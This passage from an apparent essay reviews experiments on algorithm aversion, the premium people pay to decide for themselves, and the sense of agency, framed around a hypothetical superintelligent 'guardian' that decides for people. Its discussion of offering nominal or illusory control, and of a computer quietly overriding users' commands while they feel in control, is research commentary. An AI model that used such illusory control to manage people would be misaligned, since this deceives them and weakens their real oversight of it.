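These sums illustrate the mechanism but don't measure it, because uptake and error come from different studies and the people in Study 3 chose their own method for the second round. Those who relied on themselves may have been worse or less careful forecasters than the rest, in which case the gap of 6.3 percentiles is too large. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups don't have this weakness, and they support the same conclusion. In Studies 1 and 2, every group that could adjust the model had a smaller average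 error than the group that couldn't. In the second round of Study 3, people offered limited adjustment did better than people offered free adjustment.

In a German experiment, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021, *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*) had 157 university students forecast the price of an imaginary share over ten periods. The price averaged about €100 and depended on four known factors and random noise. When students couldn't change the algorithm's forecasts, 44% used it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to €5, 69% used it, and they adjusted the forecasts by €2.11 on average.

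The algorithm alone was off by €13.40 on average. With the students' adjustments it was off by €13.52, and students who relied on themselves were off by €18.28. Adjusting increased the average error by about 12 cents among those who used the algorithm. Yet the average error of the whole group was lower when adjustment was possible (€15.14) than when it wasn't (€16.18), because more students used the algorithm. Students chose their own method, which could bias the comparison between methods but not the one between whole groups.

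### When other researchers try it

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested whether people would still want to adjust a model if they could see how it worked. They had 280 people forecast how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. The average was 190 rentals an hour, and participants read that the model's forecasts were off by 80 on average. The model added up separate contributions from six factors, such as temperature, wind and time of day. Half saw charts of these contributions, and the other half saw only a description of the model.

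Letting people move each forecast by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who used the model from 51% to 74%. The charts, which gave people a chance to understand the model, made little difference. Of the people who saw them, 64% used the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't, and this gap could be due to chance. Better explanations might do more. People saw the charts before they knew they would have to choose a method, and they didn't have to study them.

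This experiment also makes the case for tight limits less clear. The average error was 128 bicycles with the unchangeable model, 110 with the 50-bicycle limit and 100 with free adjustment. The last two figures did not differ significantly, but free adjustment did no visible harm. People in the free-adjustment group always saw the model's forecasts, whereas people in the other groups who turned the model down never did. The fourth group in Study 1 had the same arrangement, and nobody in it had an average error above 28 percentiles. An organisation that can show everyone the algorithm's forecast may therefore gain as much accuracy that way as by persuading people to accept a limit. In Study 3, where people could refuse the model under either arrangement, the limit gave better results.

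The power to adjust matters less when people already like the algorithm. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used the maths-test task with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students at a technical university. They offered participants a choice between a statistical model and another person, and said the two were equally accurate. Even when participants couldn't change the forecasts, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the forecasts freely raised this by 7 percentage points.

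Adjustment also made the forecasts slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. More people chose the model when they could adjust it, but that couldn't make up for the loss here, because the human forecasts they turned down were just as accurate as the model's. People changed 60% of the forecasts with the largest errors and 64% of the others, and they made smaller changes to those with the largest errors. They had only the information the model had already used, so they may have been unable to tell which students' forecasts would be far off.

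Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, came closest to a failed replication. They repeated the earlier work on adjustable forecasts with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites that recruit people for paid online tasks, and only partly confirmed that control over the output makes people more willing to use an algorithm. In an earlier version of the work, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, they also discuss how hard it is to replicate such experiments across these websites. That difficulty calls for caution about the exact size of the effect, since Dietvorst's second and third studies also recruited people on Mechanical Turk. But the laboratory results of Dietvorst and Gubaydullina make it unlikely that the effect occurs only in online samples.

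The table compares the experiments that reported acceptance with and without limited adjustment. Its last column shows how many times higher the odds of acceptance were when people could adjust the forecasts. The odds are the share of people who accepted the forecasts divided by the share who didn't.

| Experiment | People in the experiment | Permitted change | Uptake without it | Uptake with it | Odds multiplied by |
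|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1 | 288 | 10 percentiles | 32% | 76% | 6.7 |
| Study 1, overruling | 288 | 10 forecasts of 20 | 32% | 73% | 5.7 |
| Study 2, all limits together | 816 | 2, 5 or 10 percentiles | 47% | 70% | 2.6 |
| Study S5, algorithm | 2,014 | 5 percentiles | 46% | 69% | 2.6 |
| Study S5, another person | 2,014 | 5 percentiles | 21% | 41% | 2.6 |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | 157 | €5 | 44% | 69% | 2.8 |
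| Bohlen and colleagues | 280 | 50 bicycles | 51% | 74% | 2.7 |

Apart from Study 1, the results are very similar, despite coming from three teams and three different tasks. Study 1 is the outlier mainly because so few people accepted the unchangeable model. It was also the first and one of the smaller experiments, so its widely quoted result of 76% against 32% probably overstates the likely effect. A rise of 20 to 25 percentage points is a safer guess.

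Odds ratios of 2.6 to 2.8 convert to a Cohen's *d* between 0.5 and 0.6, a medium effect, using the standard formula *d* = ln(odds ratio) × √3 ÷ π. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23. Letting people adjust the output therefore seems to work better than most of what researchers have tried. The same analysis found a larger effect, 0.55, for changes to the setting in which people meet the algorithm, but that category doesn't measure control. The approaches Capogrosso and colleagues consider most promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms, neither of which lets people change the algorithm's output.

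### Is it control that people want?

Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the outcome but had no particular desire for more of it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'* introduces the research by putting control "at the core of the matter". If people value having some control, however little, an open guardian could satisfy them by giving up almost no control. But if they accept an adjustable model only because they expect to improve it, they might see little point in adjusting a superintelligence's decisions.

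The basic result doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because anyone who can move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles can also leave it alone. The adjustable model offers everything the unchangeable one does, plus the option to adjust, so even a person who cares only about the bonus has good reason to prefer it. Suppose a man thinks the model is sound in general but underrates students who have chosen an ambitious career. He might reject it if he can't correct this and accept it if he can, without caring about control. He would probably be overestimating his own ability to improve the forecasts.

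The results with different limits count against this explanation. If people wanted to adjust the model to correct its errors, they should have valued a limit of 10 percentiles much more than a limit of 2. In Study 2, the bonus fell by 10 cents for every 5 percentiles of error, so even perfect use of a 2-percentile adjustment would have added only about 4 cents on average to a bonus of at most 50 cents. Yet nearly as many people chose the model with the 2-percentile limit as with the 10-percentile limit. Someone who cared only about money would have switched to the model for 4 cents only if they already expected to earn almost as much with it as without it.

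The choice may have been close for many people, since they knew how accurate the model was but had no figure for themselves. Another explanation also doesn't assume that people want control. Each person saw only one limit, so someone allowed to change the forecast by 2 percentiles didn't know that others were allowed 10, and may have had little idea whether 2 was a lot. If people had seen the limits side by side, they might have cared much more about the difference. People judging a single offer may notice that they can make changes and pay little attention to how large the changes can be. That would still help a guardian that offered its subjects a very small say, but only until they began to compare it with the say they used to have.

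Being able to adjust forecasts also makes people more likely to accept them from another person, as Dietvorst and colleagues show in Study S5, in the supplement to their paper. They offered 2,014 people the forecasts of either a statistical model or an earlier participant who was not an expert. Half could change the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, and half couldn't change them. The power to adjust raised the share who chose the model from 46% to 69% and the share who chose the other person from 21% to 41%. In both cases the odds of acceptance rose about 2.6-fold.

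People were more willing to use the model than the other person whether or not they could make changes, so the power to adjust doesn't seem to work by reducing a special distrust of machines. With both the model and the person, they disliked committing themselves to forecasts they couldn't change. The researchers think this is because people expected both to make mistakes. If so, "overcoming algorithm aversion" is too narrow a name for the effect. It also means that a guardian's subjects might want a say in its decisions for much the same reasons they want one in a human government's.

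If people generally want some influence on an algorithm, they should welcome control over how it works as well as over its output. The evidence on this is mixed. Gubaydullina and colleagues let a third group of students choose how much weight the algorithm gave to investors' mood, one of the four factors. Of these students, 58% used the algorithm, compared with 44% of those who had no influence and 69% of those who could adjust the forecasts. With only about fifty students in each group, the differences between 58% and the other two figures could be due to chance. The students also knew that investors' mood affected the price less than the other three factors did, so they may have thought the choice too trivial to bother with.

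Cheng and Chouldechova compared control over the output with two kinds of control over how the model was built. Letting people choose the method used to train the model made them more willing to use it, but letting them change which facts it took into account didn't. People who controlled both the process and the output were no more willing to use the model than people who controlled only one.

That last result fits the idea that people want some control and are content once they have it. But if any influence were enough, choosing the model's inputs should have helped too, and it didn't. The kind of control seems to matter even where the amount doesn't. Gubaydullina and colleagues suspect that people want the final say over the result, even if they can change it only slightly. Their data are too limited to establish this, and Cheng and Chouldechova's finding about the choice of learning method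 is evidence against it, because the people who made that choice had no final say. People might also want the final say for several reasons, such as to prevent obvious errors or to feel responsible for the outcome.

Experiments with smaller allowances would help show whether people want control for its own sake or hope to improve the forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues tried no limit below 2 percentiles, and they acknowledge that fewer people might accept the model if they could change its forecasts by only 1. The share who accepted the model rose from 47% with no control to 68% with a limit of 2 percentiles. If the rise comes as soon as people can make any change at all, a hope of better forecasts can't be the main reason for it. If it comes gradually as the limit increases, people do care how much control they have, and the limits in Study 2 were too generous to show it.

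Gubaydullina and colleagues also did not test sham control. They chose not to deceive their students, so they gave them a real but slight influence on the algorithm. In their conclusions, they still suggest that others try the illusion of control, because it might lead people to accept the algorithm without making the forecasts worse.

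## Why do people want to keep a say?

People want a say even when another decision-maker is better, partly because they overrate their own judgement and partly because they like deciding for themselves. Experiments can separate these motives, and both seem to matter. Some people give up money to make their own choice even when they believe someone else would choose better. Researchers have also suggested that people like risky forecasts, want someone to be accountable, fear being treated as a type rather than as an individual, and dislike being replaced, though there is little evidence for some of these motives.

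If a guardian almost never erred, people who want a say only to catch mistakes would soon have no use for one, but people who enjoy deciding would still miss having a say.

Most people probably have several motives at once. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a dozen sources of resistance, and one of its examples is a driver who finds his way without a navigation app. He may think he knows a better route, or he may enjoy finding his own way, and we can't tell which by watching him drive.

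### Expecting to catch mistakes

The simplest explanation is that people expect the machine to make errors they could correct. If so, they should hand over more decisions as they come to think it more accurate. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found this pattern in three simulated tasks, which involved grammar, travel and questions about images.

After seeing how the AI performed, however, people revised their opinion of it only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If the evidence justified raising an estimate of the AI's accuracy from 60% to 80%, they would have stopped at about 70%. People who want a say so that they can catch errors may therefore keep wanting one for some time after errors have become rare.

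*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports forecasting experiments in which people were told how far off an AI had been. Their aversion to the AI disappeared as the reported error became smaller, which is what one would expect if people were mainly worried about mistakes.

People can also "correct" a machine when it has made no mistake. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately knew what the colours were worth to them, and a good trade could leave both sides better off. Everyone played three games with the same AI, which suggested offers in one, commented on the player's own offers in another, and could make offers for the player in the third.

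The AI's offers created more joint value than the players' own in all three games. But when players made the final decision, they often changed or ignored its suggestions, and the groups' total gains rose significantly only in the game where the AI could act for them. Still, 44% of players liked the suggestions best, and only 19% preferred to let the AI act. Zhu and colleagues think players were changing the offers to bring them closer to cautious social norms. Some players may have believed they were improving the offers, and others may just have wanted to do the bargaining themselves.

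### Hoping for a near-perfect answer

People may also prefer a method that is worse on average if it gives them a better chance of being almost exactly right. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) tested this idea in nine studies with 4,820 people. It found that people have "diminishing sensitivity" to forecasting error, meaning each additional unit of error bothers them less than the one before. For example, the difference between missing by zero and missing by two matters much more to them than the difference between missing by 20 and missing by 22.

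A made-up example shows why this would favour human judgement. Suppose an algorithm is always off by 9, while a human is exactly right half the time and off by 20 the other half. The algorithm has the smaller average error, 9 against 10. But if people's displeasure grows with the square root of the error, the algorithm causes a displeasure of √9 = 3 every time. The human causes none half the time and √20 ≈ 4.5 the other half, an average of about 2.2. Someone with these feelings would be consistent in choosing the human.

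Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* similarly sums up the result by saying that people will put up with more very bad forecasts if they also get more very good ones. The effect should be strongest where the future is hard to predict, because even the best possible algorithm will seldom be nearly perfect there. Dietvorst and Bharti did find that people were less willing to use the best possible algorithm in such areas.

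People may also judge an algorithm against a fixed standard. In another of Dietvorst's studies, described by Chicago Booth, people stuck with human forecasts even though they believed the algorithm would do better, because they had learned that it usually fell short of their goal. They should have compared the algorithm with the human forecasts instead.

This can't be the full explanation, because many people in the airline experiments rejected a model that they thought was more likely than they were to forecast perfectly. Diminishing sensitivity also gives people little reason to care about a two-percentile adjustment to a forecast that is usually off by about 17. Under the square-root rule, reducing an error from 2 to 0 removes about 1.4 units of displeasure, but reducing it from 20 to 18 removes only about 0.2.

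### Paying to decide for oneself

Economists use the term "control premium" for the amount people will give up to decide for themselves. It is hard to measure, because people who keep a decision may simply expect to do better by making it themselves. Researchers therefore have to find out what people believe about their chances or design the choice so that those beliefs don't matter.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) tested whether people value deciding for its own sake. Participants first set the terms on which they would hand a decision to another participant, which revealed when they found keeping it and giving it up equally attractive. Later they valued two lotteries with the same payoffs and odds as those two options, but with no decision attached. If deciding had no value in itself, the lotteries should have been worth the same to them. A large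 majority put a higher value on the lottery that matched handing over the decision, so they had been demanding extra compensation for giving the decision up.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) measured the price of keeping control more simply, by asking people to bet on themselves or on a partner answering a quiz question correctly. According to a 2012 working paper by Owens and colleagues with the same title, each person looked at logic questions from their own quiz and their partner's for 15 seconds each and estimated the chance of a correct answer. They then made ten choices between a bet that paid $20 if they answered one of their own questions correctly and one that paid $20 if their partner answered one of theirs. The screen showed both estimates as they chose.

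Suppose a woman gives herself a 50% chance and her partner a 55% chance. A bet on herself is worth 0.50 × $20 = $10 on average, and a bet on her partner is worth 0.55 × $20 = $11. If she bets on herself, she gives up $1 of expected money by her own reckoning. In general,

price of control = prize × (partner's chance − own chance).

On average, people were willing to give up between $0.62 and $1.19. The lower figure counts everyone who never visibly sacrificed money as willing to give up nothing. The bets earned about $8 on average, so these amounts were 8–15% of people's expected earnings.

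Overconfidence explained more of people's tendency to bet on themselves than the control premium did. If people had held accurate beliefs and cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves half the time. In the working paper they did so 59.9% of the time, and the researchers attribute about two-thirds of the excess to overconfidence and one-third to the wish for control. Another group saw the two questions while choosing between the bets but did not estimate any probabilities. They bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, which suggests that people act on the wish for control more often when they are not prompted to think about the odds. The published article also reports 64.9%, compared with the 56.4% that people's beliefs would have justified.

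People varied widely around this average. Under the stricter way of counting, 45 of the 69 people whose choices followed a consistent rule had no premium, 18 accepted worse odds to keep control and 6 accepted worse odds to avoid it. Almost everyone took the better bet when the two chances differed by more than 20 percentage points.

*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) comes closest to the situation of someone dealing with a superior machine, because its participants could hand decisions to an algorithm. Fifty people chose between pairs of coloured shapes. In some rounds the right shape won £10, and in others the wrong one lost £10. People had 120 practice rounds to look for a pattern, but the results were random, so nobody could do better than chance.

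They then faced another 120 pairs, each with a different algorithm, and were shown how often it was right and its fee. Someone interested only in money would have used the algorithm in half the rounds, but people used it in 29%. In winning rounds, they chose for themselves 47% of the time when the algorithm was the better option, and used the algorithm only 5% of the time when choosing for themselves was better.

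A person choosing at random could expect £5 from a winning round. On average, people were indifferent between choosing and delegating only when the algorithm was worth £8.15, so they gave up a premium of £3.15 to choose for themselves. Part of this came from overconfidence, since they thought they were right 57% of the time. Adjusting for that belief reduced the premium to £2.50. In losing rounds the premium was higher, at £4.18, or £3.53 after the same adjustment, so people didn't seem to mind being responsible for a bad result.

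Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that people knew they were losing money, because their estimates of how often they had delegated correctly were accurate on average. This inference is weaker than it looks, because people chose correctly about three times in four, and someone could guess that figure without realising that nearly all their errors were in the same direction.

Keeping control also cost a typical person only about 70p, because final pay depended on the average of ten random rounds. Choosing a shape also gave people something to do, while delegating meant watching a message for two seconds. The experiment is good evidence that people will pay a little to choose between meaningless shapes, but it doesn't show what they would pay when the stakes are high.

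The premium people place on deciding for themselves could have several sources. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) compares three in France and Japan: independence from others, power, and self-reliance. People in both countries valued control for its own sake, and self-reliance was the only significant reason. If that is right, people mainly want results to depend on their own actions, and care less about commanding others or escaping interference.

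### What people give up to keep AI from deciding

Recent experiments suggest that people are reluctant to delegate to other people as well as to machines. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, gave people paid tasks in hiring and forecasting and asked separately how willing they were to delegate to an AI and to another person. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. This agrees with the earlier finding that letting people adjust forecasts slightly makes them accept both another person's forecasts and a model's. A general wish for autonomy explains both results better than distrust of AI does.

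People may pay extra for an algorithm's advice as long as they keep the decision. In *Valuing Algorithms Over Experts*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2024) asked people what they would pay for forecasts of share prices. Participants valued an algorithm's advice more than advice from financial experts or peers. Someone who buys a forecast can still ignore it, so people who would pay a lot for advice could also demand a lot of money to give up the choice.

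In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) asked 841 people to compare algorithms and human decision-makers that offered varying amounts of control and benefits, in finance and in dating. They found little sign of a default dislike of algorithms. People traded control against benefits, but how much control they would give up for a given benefit differed between finance and dating.

### Wanting someone answerable

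A person may accept that a machine decides well and still want a human to answer for the decision. Someone refused bail, for example, may want a judge who has to look at them and give reasons. This complaint differs from saying that the machine is wrong, though people often make both at once.

*Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) offers some evidence from a game in which one person can lend money to another, who then chooses whether to repay. Borrowers were less likely to repay if the lender had delegated the decision to lend to a human agent, and even less likely if the lender had delegated it to an algorithm. Borrowers said that the lender had shown too little effort and involvement. Yet lenders were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a human.

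Decision-makers may like delegating to an AI because it relieves them of responsibility. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave 5,639 people a choice between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin supplements for seven. People could choose for themselves or delegate the decision, in which case they would never learn the outcome. They delegated significantly more often when the decision would go to an AI than when it would go to another participant.

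They also rated the AI's moral abilities more highly when they had the option of delegating to it, especially if the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech take this as a sign that people talk themselves into trusting the AI to avoid a hard choice. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* describes a more general reluctance to decide for others. So people don't want a say in everything. They might be relieved if a guardian took over the choices where every option leaves someone worse off, and they might keep the right to complain about those choices afterwards.

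### Fearing to be treated as a type

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people resist medical AI partly because they expect it to overlook what is unusual about them. The researchers called this worry "uniqueness neglect". People accept the technology more readily when it assists a doctor than when it replaces one.

Pezzo and Beckstead replied in 2020 that patients do prefer an AI to a human provider if the AI is better. They argued that researchers too often write as if no advantage could make up for people's dislike of algorithms. The two sides may be talking about different concerns. If a man with an unusual heart condition fears that the AI will misdiagnose him because he differs from most patients, a good enough record with unusual patients should reassure him. If he wants somebody to take an interest in him, a better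 diagnosis won't help. The pooled results in *AI aversion or appreciation?* suggest that this wish for personal interest is common, since people still preferred humans for personal tasks when the AI seemed more capable.

### Resisting replacement

Meehl suspected that some of his colleagues were protecting their jobs and self-image. This is plausible, but it is the least tested of the explanations. The best recent evidence comes from a survey, and it is more about people losing fulfilment than losing work.

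Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about AI agents that could carry out tasks such as booking travel, suggesting a diagnosis or supporting someone in distress. Each person judged nine of 45 tasks. They were keener on automation when they trusted the agent, expected to save money or had used AI for the task before, and less keen when they feared it would make the activity less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no independent difference.

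In their own words, many people wanted the agent to do most of the work and a human to keep the final authority. They also said what they would pay for each agent, but nobody had to buy one, so their answers are weaker evidence than choices with real money. The survey also can't show cause and effect, because people who already dislike AI may be quick to say that it would spoil an activity.

Wheeler and colleagues also cite an audit by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 occupations. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary. The workers may have been protecting their jobs or the parts they enjoyed, or they may have known something about the work that the experts didn't.

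### If the guardian almost never errs

Suppose an open guardian has been right about nearly everything for decades. The table shows, for each reason people might want a say, what should happen to that wish and whether nominal control could satisfy it.

| Why people want a say | What happens to the wish | Could nominal control satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| To catch errors | Fades, but slowly | For a while, if they can make real corrections |
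| To have a chance of a near-perfect answer | Fades where events are predictable | Only where a small change could make the answer almost perfect |
| To decide for themselves | Persists, but acting on it costs more | Perhaps, if a small influence feels like deciding |
| To have someone answerable | Persists | Not unless it can hold the guardian to account |
| To be treated as an individual | Persists if they want personal attention | Partly, if it lets them explain their circumstances |
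| To avoid being replaced | Persists and may grow | Hardly |

The wish to catch errors should fade only if people can see the guardian's record. If they can't tell its good decisions from its bad ones, or suspect that it is skillfully pursuing the wrong goals, they have as much reason to keep a check on it as before. People might also still want near-perfect answers about things nobody can predict well, such as whether a marriage will last. Even an excellent forecaster would often be wrong about these, and people might prefer their own hunches.

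The value of deciding for oneself behaves differently, because a better guardian leaves the wish intact but raises its price. Let *g* be the guardian's chance of being right, *s* the person's own chance, *B* the value of a right decision and *c* the value the person puts on deciding. The person will keep the decision as long as

*c* > (*g* − *s*) × *B*.

In the shapes experiment, *s* was 50% and *B* was £10. If participants had been offered a free algorithm that was always right, keeping control would have cost them £5 a round, more than the average premium in either the winning rounds (£3.15) or the losing ones (£4.18). The average participant would therefore have handed over the choice, though premiums varied so much that some people would probably have kept it. The quiz results support this, since almost nobody bet on themselves when the alternative had much better odds.

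So people could keep wanting full control under a guardian but seldom be willing to pay for it. This assumes that *c* stays small as the stakes rise. These experiments didn't test that, and a woman who would let an algorithm pick shapes for £5 might not let it choose her husband for any amount of money.

Nominal control has almost no downside, so it could be worth offering even if it gave people only a tenth of the pleasure of deciding. It is hard to know how much of that pleasure it keeps. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that people want to be authors of what happens to them, and links this to their willingness to use an algorithm once they can slightly influence its forecast. If so, a narrow say might satisfy much of that wish. But if people value self-reliance, as the French and Japanese results suggest, a narrow say would do much less for them,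 because their lives would still depend almost entirely on the guardian.

People's wish to decide might also weaken if they felt outclassed. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* describes how people who feel ineffective as decision-makers give up freedom of choice to coercive leaders in return for economic security. Everyone might feel ineffective next to a superintelligence. A guardian could then see little demand for control and wrongly conclude that people had never cared about it.

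People who mind being replaced would gain the least from having a say. A surgeon whom the guardian has replaced would still have no patients, even if she got a vote on how it runs the hospitals and her side won.

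## What happens to the feeling of agency when a machine does the work?

People usually feel less in control when a machine takes over whole steps of a task. But if the machine helps them do better while they keep acting, they can feel at least as in control as before, even though their actions have less effect. In one experiment, people steering a dot across a screen felt more in control when a computer ignored nearly half of their commands.

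A limited say in a guardian's decisions could satisfy people's wish to decide for themselves only if using it felt like deciding. Psychologists study a simple form of that feeling called the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing one's actions and, through them, events in the world. A driver who turns the wheel and sees the car turn usually has this feeling, while a passenger doesn't. People can also have it without any real influence, because they sometimes feel they caused events that they did not.

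### How the feeling arises

According to the comparator model, the brain predicts the result of each movement and compares the prediction with what the person actually senses. If they match, the person feels "I did that". If a lamp comes on two seconds after someone presses the switch, the match is poorer and the feeling is weaker. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, give the example of tickling. People can't tickle themselves because the brain predicts the touch, which makes it feel weaker.

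The model doesn't explain every case. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) describes an experiment by Wegner and colleagues in which people stood still in front of a mirror while a helper behind them held out both arms and moved them. People who heard each movement announced beforehand reported some control over the helper's hands. They hadn't moved, so they had no prediction of their own movement to compare with what they saw. They seem to have inferred control because the hands did what they had just been thinking of.

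People also draw such inferences after the event. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018) had people steer a dot to a target that kept changing colour unpredictably. Reaching the target counted as success if it was white at that moment and failure if it was blue. The steering was almost the same either way, but people reported more control when they had succeeded.

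Cue integration theory proposes that people's feeling of agency draws on both prediction and inference, with more weight given to whichever seems more reliable at the time. A driver whose car responds instantly can check each turn of the wheel against how the car moves, while the captain of a slow-responding tanker has to rely more on whether the ship ends up in the right place.

### Measuring it in milliseconds

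The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control they felt, usually on a numbered scale. The answers are easy to understand but easily biased. Wen, Kuroki and Asama warn that people who notice that a task has several versions tend to rate them differently, even if they felt equally in control in all of them.

An indirect measure of the feeling of agency relies on a quirk in how people perceive time. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) asked nine people to watch a clock hand that went round every 2.56 seconds and report where it stood when they pressed a key or heard a tone. In some blocks they either pressed the key whenever they liked, with no tone, or heard a tone without pressing anything. In others the tone came 250 milliseconds after the key press, and they judged the time of one or the other.

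On average, people judged a key press on its own to be 6 milliseconds later than it was, and a tone on its own to be 15 milliseconds later. When the press produced the tone, they judged the press to be 21 milliseconds late and the tone to be 31 milliseconds early. The two events had moved towards each other in their minds by

(21 − 6) + (15 + 31) = 15 + 46 = 61 milliseconds.

Relative to people's timing of each event on its own, the perceived gap between the events shrank from 250 milliseconds to 189. Haggard and colleagues named this effect intentional binding. To test whether it depended on voluntary action, they also used magnetic pulses to the brain to make people's hands twitch. For comparison, they aimed the pulse at a different part of the brain, so people heard the machine click but didn't move.

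| Event 250 ms before the tone | Shift in its perceived time | Shift in the tone's perceived time | Change in the perceived gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Click without movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

In a second experiment, with twelve people, the effect shrank as the delay between the key press and the tone grew. The tone seemed 97 milliseconds early when the delay was always 250 milliseconds, but only 11 milliseconds early when it was always 650. The effect was also weaker when people couldn't predict the delay.

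Many later researchers ask people how long the gap lasted and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, consider this less robust than the clock, but it suits tasks in which people have to look at something else. They used the clock to compare two ways of making a computer beep. The gap shrank by 43 milliseconds when people pressed a button and by 109 milliseconds when they tapped their own arm. Both actions gave people the same power over the beep, so the way a control works can apparently change the feeling of agency without changing how much influence people have.

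### When the autopilot takes over

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested how the feeling of agency changes as a machine does more of the work. They asked 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, to supervise a simulated flight. In each trial, another plane appeared on the flight path, and the participant or the machine had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to put it into effect.

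At the lowest level of automation, the person did all three. At the second level, the computer chose the heading. At the third, it also set the heading, and the person only pressed the button. At the highest level, the person just watched. A message then showed whether the danger had passed, after a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. People estimated this delay after every trial, and after each block of nine trials they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

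With each step up in automation, people's ratings fell and their estimates of the delay grew. At the three levels where people pressed the button, it always did the same thing, and nothing happened until they pressed it. Yet they felt less responsible for the manoeuvre when the computer had chosen the heading, and even less when it had also set it. This is discouraging for an arrangement in which a guardian draws up the plans and people approve them, because people could have a real veto and still have little sense that the result was theirs.

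The ratings and time estimates were strongly correlated (an average of −0.84 within each person), although each correlation uses only four levels of automation. A bigger problem is that automation made no clear difference to the estimates at the shortest delay, 0.75 seconds. Haggard and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, with binding strongest at short delays and nearly gone by 0.65 seconds. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the right delay for binding depends on the task, which may be true, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

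*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports an experiment in which 24 people used a joystick to make a robot arm grasp objects and had a dial to set how much help they wanted. This experiment also found that more help from the robot weakened people's sense of agency.

### Help that leaves the feeling intact

More automation doesn't always mean a weaker sense of agency. In their second experiment, Coyle and colleagues had 24 people move a mouse pointer to whichever of two targets they preferred, while a program pulled the pointer towards the nearest one. When they hit the target, a beep sounded after a short delay, and they estimated how long the delay was. With no help, they underestimated the delay by 16.8 milliseconds on average, and with mild help by 16.3. With medium help they overestimated it by 9.9 milliseconds, and with strong help by 4.5.

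People's comments suggest that they noticed even the mild help, but it had no measurable effect on their sense of agency. The researchers suggest that there may be a tipping point beyond which help begins to weaken the feeling, though the evidence for one is thin. Individual results varied by far more than the 26-millisecond jump between mild and medium help, and the overall difference between the four levels only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The feeling also did not weaken further at the highest level, where the pointer flew to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse.

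Wen and colleagues went further and had a computer ignore some of people's commands to help them do a task better. Seventeen students used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible. The dot responded 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds after each key press, and the longer delays made it hard to steer. In half of the trials, whenever the dot was heading roughly the right way, the computer ignored any command that would turn it away from the square. Nobody told the students about this, though they knew that the dot might sometimes respond slowly or be out of their control.

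In these trials, the computer ignored 31.5% of commands at the shortest delay, 43.5% at the middle one and 50.4% at the longest. At the two longer delays, the students finished faster and felt more in control of the dot when the computer interfered. Only one student noticed that many commands had no effect while the dot was heading for the square. At the shortest delay, the interference improved neither their speed nor their sense of control.

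This pattern fits cue integration theory. When the dot responded almost at once, students could compare its movements with their commands, but when it lagged they couldn't, so they judged their control by how well they were doing. Performance didn't fully account for their sense of control, though, because students who had help and a 400-millisecond delay felt less in control than they did without help at a 100-millisecond delay, even though they performed about as well.

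An open guardian would tell people about its help, so it matters whether the effect persists when people know they are being helped. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes a similar experiment in which Inoue and colleagues told people about the assistance beforehand. People still felt more in control when the computer improved their performance. Metcalfe and Greene had earlier found that players of a simple computer game felt more in control when a lenient rule counted near misses as hits, even though they knew that much of their success was not their own doing.

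### How little influence is enough?

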